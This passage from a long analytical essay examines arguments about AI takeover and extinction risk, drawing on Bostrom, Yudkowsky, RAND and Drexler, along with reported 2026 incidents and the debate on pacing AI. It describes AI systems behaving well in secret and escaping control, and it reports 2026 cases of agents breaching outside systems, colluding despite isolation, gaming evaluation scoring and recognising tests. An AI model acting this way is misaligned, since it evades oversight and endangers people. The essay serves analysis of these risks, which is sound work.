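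3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, behaves well in front of people and, if necessary, escapes from their control.
4. It carries out the plan openly, because nobody can stop it any longer.

The system could use a weapon at the start of the fourth phase. Bostrom suggested that it might spread tiny replicators thinly around the world beforehand and have them all act at once. Nanotechnology would let the system make things without human factories, and it would not need a large stockpile because a few machines can copy themselves. Freitas had worried about human attackers using the same tactic.

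Bostrom did not want his conclusion to rest on any of these details. He argued that people can predict roughly how a contest with a superintelligence would end "without knowing anything about the detailed means". The usual comparison is with chess, where a beginner playing a grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves.

In chess, though, both players start with equal pieces. A superintelligence would start with no army, factory or laboratory of its own, while people would have all of them. A grandmaster who gives up enough pieces before the game can lose to a beginner. The comparison is convincing only if greater intelligence can make up for such a poor starting position, which is much of what the third and fourth premises claim.

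### Whether the argument still needs nanotechnology

Some people sympathetic to the argument thought nanotechnology made it harder to believe. *For FAI* (short for "friendly" AI), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that writers brought in molecular machines while ignoring the physics, which set off "every crackpot alarm" its author had. The critique of "diamondoid bacteria" later developed this complaint into a technical argument. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse listed AI takeover and nanotechnology as separate dangers of very fast technological progress.

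Yudkowsky and Soares have also moved nanotechnology to a later point in the story. The second part of their book describes one way that extinction might happen. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced model named Sable. Sable escapes, acquires money and human helpers, and causes an epidemic. The survivors rely on AI for medicine and for work that the dead used to do, so they build it more computers and robots. More exotic technology appears only towards the end, when people have already lost. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that events would go this way.

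This version is easier to defend as feasible. Nobody has built an assembler, but epidemics are familiar and people do work for pay. It also shows where people might interrupt the plan. On the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that governments could require laboratories to check DNA orders for known dangers. It adds that much better internet security would make it harder for an AI to hide copies of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such measures to make the world only "a little more secure".

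The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, thinks an AI could cause human extinction without any new weapon. Its article *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once an AI has control, it could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides show that people with simple tools can kill enormous numbers of others. The AI would also not need to act quickly, because people would probably never regain control.

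If this is right, the third premise drops out, but the argument depends much more on the fifth. The article's examples begin after the AI has won. To get there without a decisive weapon, the AI would have to gain power over governments and armies by stealing money, breaking into computers, or persuading and blackmailing people. Each method can give it influence over particular people or organisations, but controlling every country is much harder, and no human ruler has managed it even with armies and police. Even if people survived, though, permanent rule by a machine with the wrong goals would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because it would destroy humanity's potential.

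The possible means have different weaknesses:

| Means | What it would offer the system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines | Fast production without human factories | Nobody knows whether a general assembler can work |
| Pathogens | Wide spread from a small beginning | Results are hard to predict, and isolated people may survive |
| Robots | Work that continues when people are gone | People still build, power and repair them |
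| Hired or deceived people | Physical help now | They can notice, refuse or tell someone |

### Experiments, factories and supply chains

The need for physical experiments would hold back both a superintelligence and a human team that uses AI. Intelligence alone cannot supply a missing fact, and thinking a million times as fast would not make cells grow any faster.

Yudkowsky's answer is that a much better thinker would learn far more from each observation. In a 2008 essay he suggested that an ideal reasoner might think of general relativity after watching three frames of film of a falling apple. Even if he is right, gravity follows a short law that applies everywhere, while no short law describes the human immune system, which is the product of a long series of evolutionary accidents. Better reasoning should help most where a few principles explain everything and least where there are many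 arbitrary details. Software is closer to the first kind of problem, and a system can also test its ideas on a copy within seconds. Medicine and manufacturing are closer to the second.

Building the weapon would take time as well. An advanced computer chip takes around three months to manufacture, and the machines that make it come from a handful of suppliers with long waiting lists. A system working in secret would also have to make its purchases look ordinary and find people or robots to receive them. Hiring many people would increase the chance that one became suspicious.

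An AI system could wait out slow supply chains, but waiting would be risky for it. Its developer may replace it within a year or two, and another company may build a stronger system with different goals. A system that expected this might act before it was ready, which would give people a better chance of defeating it. Delay protects people most when someone is looking for signs of trouble.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

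RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the most direct attempt to examine the third and fourth premises. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this.

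They did not estimate a probability or ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone. They asked whether it could succeed. They also set a strict standard, since the collapse of civilisation did not count if enough people survived to continue the species. The researchers worked through three dangers that people already take seriously:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they thought people were too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
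- **Pathogens.** They could not decide whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out. Isolated communities were the main obstacle, because the AI would have to find some further way to reach them.
- **Geoengineering.** Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The researchers concluded that enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable, and that the amount required was less than the weight of plastic that people produce in a year.

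Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers found it unclear how AI would help bring this about. Industry on that scale would need many workers and be hard to hide, whoever ran it.

A disease would have to kill almost everyone to cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only about 8,000 people, a disease would have to kill 99.9999 per cent. However, the survivors might be too scattered to find one another, so a somewhat less deadly disease could be enough. The researchers accepted that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an AI might combine several methods.

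They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the three scenarios:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to keep working when no people were left to maintain it.

They thought the attempt would fail without all four. They did not find this combination impossible, and Vermeer says somebody might even create it by accident.

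The third and fourth conditions are in tension. An AI that depends on human helpers has to keep enough of society running to support them, but to cause human extinction it must eventually do without them. It would need to build its own means of survival before it attacked, which would require a lot of visible construction. The Existential Risk Observatory would reply that construction need not be secret if people have already lost control, or if they are building the robots for their own reasons.

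RAND's first condition, that the AI has extinction as an objective, makes sense for the study's three scenarios because they require deliberate effort, but it may not apply to every route to extinction. Bostrom's 2014 book also describes a system that would cause extinction without aiming to. The system ignores people and covers the Earth with power plants and factories, so humans die out as other species do when they lose their habitat.

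Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but his team did not analyse that case. Leaving it out made the study much more concrete, since scientists know a good deal about warheads, diseases and gases. It also means the study cannot refute Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence would use something people have not thought of. That claim is very difficult to test with any list of scenarios. RAND's work is most useful as evidence against the assumption that an AI with access to today's weapons could easily kill all humans.

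### One agent or many services

Bostrom's scenario involves one AI with no serious rival. He says an AI has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking, technological research or making money only if its ability there greatly exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that hacks better than any person does not have the hacking superpower if other people have machines that can protect against it.

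Here Drexler objects to the fifth premise. He separates "supercapabilities", which are abilities far above the human level, from "superpowers". Developers would probably reach supercapabilities through many separate services, including ones that design software and detect attacks. If so, people would have these services before anybody built a superintelligent agent with broad goals, and could use them to prepare strong defences while no hostile machine existed to interfere.

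The systems might instead collude. Drexler thinks people can readily prevent this, because a system that proposes a plot to another risks being reported. Developers can increase that risk by giving the systems different training and tasks, and by having some of them check the others' work.

The same services could also help bad actors and make a dangerous agent easier to build. Drexler says that his approach reduces the problem of controlling such agents but does not solve it. He is more concerned about what people will choose to do with advanced AI systems than about what the systems might choose to do, which he considers relatively manageable.

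The risk depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and that the first mind to pass some threshold might decide everyone's future. He noted that humans differ only slightly from chimpanzees, yet developed all the technology because they passed the important thresholds first. If one AI system pulled ahead in that way, the others would be as little help as chimpanzees, though no system would have such an advantage if several advanced together.

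So far, progress has looked more like the second case, with several companies releasing models of similar ability within months of one another. This supports Drexler's view, but it may not last, because AI that does most AI research could give the leading company a much larger advantage. Similar abilities would also be less reassuring if all the systems were trained in similar ways and shared the same faults.

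### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about unsanctioned AI behaviour came from artificial tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In its August investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

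The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations without authorisation during evaluations that its staff had set up incorrectly. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models published malware that ran on 15 systems.

METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. They used an outside company's computers to try to get a better result on a test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes recent agents as acting "maliciously", but METR's account contains no sign that these agents were trying to harm people or keep power.

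The incident is still relevant to the second premise. To reach a limited goal, the agents took something nobody had offered them, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. This also weakens Drexler's suggestion that systems with bounded tasks will stay within bounds, although he would say that the evaluation gave the agents too much freedom. The incident does not show whether a more capable system would regard people as an obstacle.

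The agents' cooperation also challenges Drexler's expectation that collusion would be fragile, since hundreds of agents managed it. The case shows that collusion can arise where developers expect isolation to prevent it. But the agents all came from one developer and lacked the mixture of different systems and mutual checks that Drexler recommends, so the case does not show that his precautions would fail.

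Neither company's agents came close to meeting RAND's four conditions. They reached outside computers, which is part of the second condition, and nobody identified them for a few days. But they had no weapon, laboratory or independent source of power, and their developers could shut them down. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found that current systems could not cause people to lose control of AI. To do so, systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The incidents happened after the review appeared in February, and they give some reason to update its judgement on access and oversight. The developers' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons mainly measure what a model can do for a human user, so they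 do not establish whether an AI could obtain such weapons for its own ends.

The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. RAND had already identified the difficulty of tracing such attacks in an exercise described in *Infinite Potential*. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how the United States dealt with other countries. A government that mistook a rogue system for a foreign enemy might retaliate against the wrong target.

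Identifying the system would not be enough to stop it. Other RAND researchers have considered three last resorts against an AI that had spread beyond its developer's control: another AI designed to find and destroy it, a shutdown of parts of the global internet, and a nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics. It is uncertain whether any of them would work, and each could do serious damage to the people it was meant to protect.

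## Small groups, defences and the order of arrival

If a government had to shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI, it would be because defences had not arrived in time. Bostrom worried about the same problem with nanotechnology. He expected dangerous replicators to arrive before adequate protection against them, and he called the time in between a "period of vulnerability". During that period, safety would depend on keeping the technology from people who would misuse it.

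The danger in such a period depends on how long it lasts, how many people have the weapon, how likely each is to use it and how often an attempt succeeds. Most proposed remedies are meant to reduce at least one of these.

### The active shield

Drexler proposed an active shield against hostile replicators in *Engines of Creation*. Vast numbers of microscopic machines would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs. The shield would have to cope with whatever an intelligent enemy could design, and it would have to leave living things and useful machines alone.

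Bostrom's view that a shield would be harder to develop than a replicator is plausible. An attacker needs one design that can survive in one kind of place, while the shield's designers have to protect soil, oceans and living bodies everywhere against designs they have not seen. Drexler similarly pointed out that a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. An attacker could also test a replicator in a sealed tank, but the defenders could test their shield only against attacks they had thought of.

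One advantage of the shield is that factories could make its machines in advance, so the machines would not have to feed or copy themselves in the wild. They could also outnumber an outbreak from the start if they found it early. If a replicator copied itself every 1,000 seconds and the shield inspected every spot once an hour, the shield would find no more than about a dozen copies of each original. With daily inspections, there would be time for 86 doublings, and the replicators would run out of nearby food long before then. Slower replicators would give the shield more time.

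A working shield would create a political problem, because machines that could reach every living cell could also spy on people or kill them. Other governments would want to know who controlled the machines. A country that built a shield alone might appear to its rivals to be preparing an attack.

### How investment changes the balance

Bostrom treated the attacker's advantage as a feature of the technology. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI and international security, argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that it can also depend on how much both sides invest. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, extra investment by both sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. For instance, a few soldiers cannot guard a long border, so a small invading force can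 find a gap. With enough soldiers on both sides, the defenders can cover the whole border.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument for software. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws, that the attacker and the defender search equally hard and independently, and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Average number the attacker can use |
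|---|---|
| 5 per cent | about 1 |
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 95 per cent | about 1 |
| 99 per cent | 0.2 |

If AI raised both sides from 5 to 50 per cent, attackers would gain, but a further rise to 99 per cent would benefit defenders. Better AI could therefore make computers less safe for some years and then safer than before. The later gain depends on programmers repairing flaws faster than they add new ones, and on users installing the repairs.

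The argument is less reassuring for biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to every user within days, but nobody can update the human body that way. An attacker might also keep designing new pathogens, so defenders would have no fixed list of flaws to work through. General protections such as clean air and good masks partly avoid this problem because they work against many germs, including unknown ones. The active shield might also become effective only after a very large investment, as the difference between hourly and daily inspections suggests. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore gives a reason to think that a period of vulnerability could end, but it does not rule one out.

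### What wider access does to the risk

As before, the yearly chance that at least one of *N* people uses a weapon is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is each person's own chance of using it. If *p* is one in ten million, the results are:

| People with access | Chance of use in one year | Chance of use within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1 per cent | about 10 per cent |
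| 1 million | about 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 10 million | 63 per cent | over 99.99 per cent |

As long as the risk that a weapon will be used is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who can use it. A weapon that only a thousand specialists could use might stay unused for centuries. If ten million people could use it, it would probably be used within two years, even if they were no more violent than the specialists.

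The formula's first assumption is that people decide independently. But a war, an ideology or news of an earlier attack can influence many people at once. Suppose that nobody attempts an attack in half of all years and that *p* is twice as high in the other half. The average number of attacks is the same, but with ten million people, at least one attack would occur in 43 per cent of years instead of 63 per cent. This clustering lowers the risk if a single attack could end civilisation, because further attacks in a bad year make no difference. It raises the risk if the damage becomes irreparable only after hundreds of attacks in quick succession.

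The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds, but real attacks often fail. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but it had earlier released anthrax in the city without causing a known case. If only one attempt in 20 succeeded, the yearly risk from ten million people would fall from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. AI could increase the number of people able to try and the share who succeed, although trials of uplift have so far measured only a small part of this effect.

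The formula also omits defences. A defence that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would reduce the yearly risk from ten million people to about 1 per cent, but only if its failures were random. If one attacker found a design that always got through and published it, the defence would fail against everyone who copied it.

The premise about access is therefore strongest for a weapon that is easy to copy, takes little skill to use and works reliably. A replicator would fit this description only once general-purpose assemblers were common. AI already fits part of it, because people can copy a model, but they would still need materials and a laboratory for an attack outside cyberspace.

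### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) developed his image of an urn of inventions into a general theory. It starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb without fissile material, using only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this case "easy nukes".

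In this imaginary history, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics only makes people wonder what the government is hiding. Once the secret is out, extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what happens destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors give up glass and electricity and live with informants and police raids. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb any more.

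The hypothesis is that some level of technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his description of the present world, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing even the most serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
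- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That death toll is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but it is well below his standard for an existential risk. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention could cause extinction. Bostrom outlines a stricter version about existential catastrophe but uses the lower threshold in most of the paper, because region-wide destruction would be enough to justify drastic measures.

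He sorts the possible dangers into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Nuclear rivals that could each win by striking first |
| 2b | Very many people gain from an action that does a little damage | A much more severe form of global warming |
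| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to release | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

For Type 1, ease of use and destructiveness can make up for each other. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people build a weapon in a year. If the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive the technology's spread, but if it were a germ that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

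A replicator or pathogen that a small group could release is a Type 1 danger. The arms race that Gubrud predicted is Type 2a, and Bostrom lists atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of killer drones and AI among the possible sources of this type. A superintelligence disaster could be Type 0 or Type 2a. It is Type 0 if the developers wrongly believed the system was safe and would have built it even without rivals. It is Type 2a if they knew about the danger but feared that a less careful rival would finish first. Better safety research might prevent a Type 0 disaster, but preventing a Type 2a disaster would also require an agreement among the rivals.

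Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. In a later version for the magazine Aeon, he and Matthew van der Merwe call it an open question but say it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also warns that policies designed around extreme and very unlikely cases may turn out badly.

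Hanson's request for data is a fair response to people who say the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It is a weaker response to Bostrom, who worries about a sudden break with the past. Nobody could have foreseen the atomic bomb from records of attacks before 1945. But a hypothesis that past evidence can hardly count against is a weak basis for burdensome policies, unless people can point to a particular technology and explain how it would work.

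### Giving up, keeping secrets and controlling access

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Bostrom considers this hopeless as a general policy. Stopping every dangerous invention would mean stopping nearly all invention, and he counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He does support giving up particular technologies, such as laser uranium enrichment, which could make nuclear weapons easier to produce in return for slightly cheaper nuclear energy.

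Scientists often say that somebody else will make a discovery if they don't. Bostrom replies that their work would be a waste of time if it didn't make the discovery come sooner. Delaying a discovery by even a month can help if the world faces a significant risk every month until a defence is ready.

Enforcement is the main weakness of any ban. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because limited cheating does little harm. He argued that a ban on replicators would have to prevent all cheating, and he doubted that this was achievable for a technology with large commercial value.

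Secrecy fails for the same mathematical reason that wide access is dangerous. If 100 scientists know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. The one who publishes may mean well but misjudge the danger, a problem that Bostrom and two colleagues have named the "unilateralist's curse". Past attempts at secrecy have had mixed results. Szilard persuaded some physicists to hold back work on fission before the war, but others refused. In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published an article on the secret of the hydrogen bomb despite the government's attempt to stop it. Bostrom suspects that a later argument among scientists over whether to publish certain research on bird flu drew more attention to the results than publication alone would have. He concludes that censorship can at best delay the spread of knowledge,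 since other people can rediscover what somebody has hidden.

Licensing and monitoring are more promising when a weapon needs special equipment. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Employers could also check people who work with dangerous germs. The United States has required such checks since the anthrax letters of 2001, but Bostrom finds two gaps. Rules differ between countries, so a dangerous person can look for the country with the laxest, and the rules focus on samples of germs, although the danger increasingly comes from information.

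Drexler proposed sealed assembler laboratories, in which researchers could use assemblers inside a tamper-proof container that would destroy its contents if anyone tried to open it. Many people could then study assemblers without being able to take one away. AI companies already do something similar when they let outsiders use a model over the internet without giving them its files. In both cases the protection ends if someone steals the assembler or the model, or builds a copy elsewhere.

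Another approach is to reduce the number of people who want to attack. According to the access formula, halving *p* would halve the risk when few people have the weapon, but with ten million people it would only reduce the yearly risk from 63 to 39 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the possible values of that required number are spread evenly over three powers of ten, a halving covers about a tenth of the range, and over six powers of ten about a twentieth. His estimate is sensible for an unknown weapon, but too pessimistic for a known one that few people can make.

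### Pre-emptive force

In 2002 Bostrom argued that a powerful country, or a group of countries, should be ready to use force as a last resort. He described a scenario in which replicator designs are already on the internet when a laboratory builds the first assembler, other laboratories are only a few steps behind, and a defensive shield is much further off. He thought somebody would then sooner or later destroy the biosphere unless the leading countries stopped the technology from spreading.

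Bostrom wanted the leaders to start with an agreement that would restrict the uses of assemblers for a time and monitor compliance. They would then press any country that refused to join. If persuasion failed, they would threaten force and, if necessary, use it. He argued that a country which went ahead without adequate rules would be committing aggression, because it would endanger everyone more than if it had fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the attack should be no larger than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to ordinary people in the country. He also thought governments should discuss the case in advance, because democracies would find it hard to act before a disaster and there might be no chance to act after the first one.

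The conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts every detail of the story, but real leaders would be relying on uncertain intelligence about a secret programme and disputed forecasts of what it might produce. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. A similar mistake about a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the policy was meant to prevent.

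The policy is also poorly suited to nanotechnology. Assemblers could be hidden in a workshop, which is partly why Bostrom feared them, so an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. Large data centres are much easier to find, so threats of force might work better against the training of advanced AI, at least until smaller computers could be used for it. With either technology, a country that expected an attack would have a strong reason to hide its work, speed it up and prepare to strike first.

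### Mass surveillance and world government

If a dangerous invention needed only common materials, Bostrom thinks governments would have to watch everybody. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost $140 per person a year, or a little over a trillion dollars worldwide. Bostrom puts this at less than 1 per cent of world output and thinks savings on ordinary crime might cover it.

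Innocent people would vastly outnumber plotters, so errors would be a serious problem. Bostrom supposes that after losing a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the system would have to wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000 to stay within even that ratio. In a world of eight billion people, that limit would allow about 800,000 innocent prisoners for about 8,000 plotters. Harsh treatment on this scale might also turn some people into attackers.

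The deeper objection is that the remedy could itself become a catastrophe. A government with such a system could identify its opponents before they organised. If nobody could ever overthrow that government, the result would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom accepts that the danger is real and says the name of the system's tag, the "freedom tag", is deliberately Orwellian. In an undated interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années* ("Humans could benefit from AI for thousands of years"), he lists totalitarian surveillance alongside autonomous weapons and cyberweapons as harmful uses of AI.

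He replies that the system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone saw a recording, and that software could hide everything an investigator did not need. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic, and that governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. But the safeguards would have to survive every later government, including one that came to power because people were frightened.

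Surveillance within countries would do little about an arms race between them. It might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. For Type 2a dangers, Bostrom wants some form of global governance strong enough to forbid the destructive use of a technology and to inspect every country for compliance. But if a world government fell under the control of one ideology, there would be no other country where people could try something better.

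Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, though he says he is not judging whether they are desirable overall. He recommends starting with narrower measures in fields such as biotechnology. The evidence supports these much better than the broad ones. A rule about DNA orders addresses a danger that scientists can describe, costs little and is easy to repeal. The Panopticon would create a known danger in order to guard against weapons that nobody has yet identified.

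A government that waits to see a specific threat before building the system may act too late, because construction would take years and Bostrom imagines a case where somebody works out how to misuse a new scientific paper within days. His doubts about waiting for international cooperation have some support, since the nuclear powers knew about the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. But countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

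### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

If people cannot prevent an invention, they may still be able to influence when it arrives. In 2002, Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Vaccines and disease monitoring should come before the means to make new pathogens, and a shield against replicators should come before the replicators.

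He applied the same idea to nanotechnology and superintelligence, and preferred that superintelligence arrive first. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a well-made superintelligence could then help with everything else. It would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, which some people might think a safer route to superintelligence than AI.

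A shorter period of vulnerability lowers the total risk if attackers work at the same pace as before. At a 1 per cent risk each year, the total would be 18 per cent over 20 years and 2 per cent over two years. But a superintelligence might also bring dangerous replicators sooner, or help attackers as much as defenders. Gubrud feared the order of arrival that Bostrom preferred. Bostrom was thinking of a superintelligence that served humanity as a whole, while Gubrud was thinking of rival governments that would have less time to adjust.

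The preference depends on how the order of arrival changes the risk from each technology. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent chance if people face it alone but 2 per cent if a friendly superintelligence helps them. The total risk is then 36 per cent if nanotechnology comes first and about 22 per cent if superintelligence does.

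Bostrom's argument treats the risk from superintelligence as the same in either order, but a delay would give researchers time to make it safer. With these figures, developing nanotechnology first would be the better choice only if the delay cut that risk from 20 per cent to below 2 per cent. If the chance of disaster from nanotechnology without superintelligence were only 5 per cent, a cut from 20 to 17 per cent would be enough. Nobody is close to building a general assembler, so the danger from nanotechnology gives little reason to hurry AI today. Someone more worried about engineered pathogens could make the same argument about them, but would have to count the help that AI may give to people making pathogens while superintelligence is still being developed.

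### The calls to slow AI

In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for slower AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was necessary, according to the news agency ANI. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want a global ban on advanced AI and the computing facilities that support it.

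Bostrom describes this difficulty under Type 2a. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. All of them may prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down first. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But according to Rodriguez, it released Astra even though outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have also allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections.

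Agreement between countries would be harder still. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race among companies and countries could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Unlike missiles, improvements in software may leave inspectors with nothing to count.

Bostrom's own latest paper on the subject leans towards speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a fatal disease. People who never build superintelligence will still die, mostly of age and illness, while a successful one might cure them. He supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance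 that superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch would lengthen the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, his models often favour moving quickly until developers have a system capable of general intelligence, then pausing before they put it fully to use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his models, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He also fears that AI just short of this level could spread bioweapons and drone swarms. As in his earlier argument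 about the period of vulnerability, a long wait would then leave people exposed to those dangers for longer without superintelligence to protect them.

The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and leaves out the future generations on which he based his 2013 case for preventing extinction. Under his assumptions, each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. Someone who gives equal weight to all future lives would count only the chance of some other existential catastrophe during the delay against waiting. If that chance were 0.1 per cent a year, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify the wait. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that this view could justify very long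 delays.

Bostrom does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a final verdict. In a note at the head of the online version, he explains that he had planned a second analysis, about how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside for length and may never write it. That analysis would answer the question he asked in 2002, so without it the paper cannot show that he now thinks haste would make extinction less likely.

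His warnings about badly designed pauses apply regardless of whose interests count. Some countries might cheat and move the work into secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift the work from companies to armies, and a body strong enough to enforce the pause could become oppressive. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly and dangerously once it ended. These warnings resemble the objections to bans and surveillance, and they apply most strongly to a long, worldwide pause.

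The short pause that Bostrom favours avoids some of these problems, but developers would have to stop when the system was most valuable and their rivals might be only months behind. In his interview with Watson, he calls the present a better time to develop superintelligence than the world wars or the Cold War would have been. Even so, OpenAI's pause over Astra lasted a few weeks, while many of his models imply a pause of months or years.

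## How likely experts have thought these catastrophes

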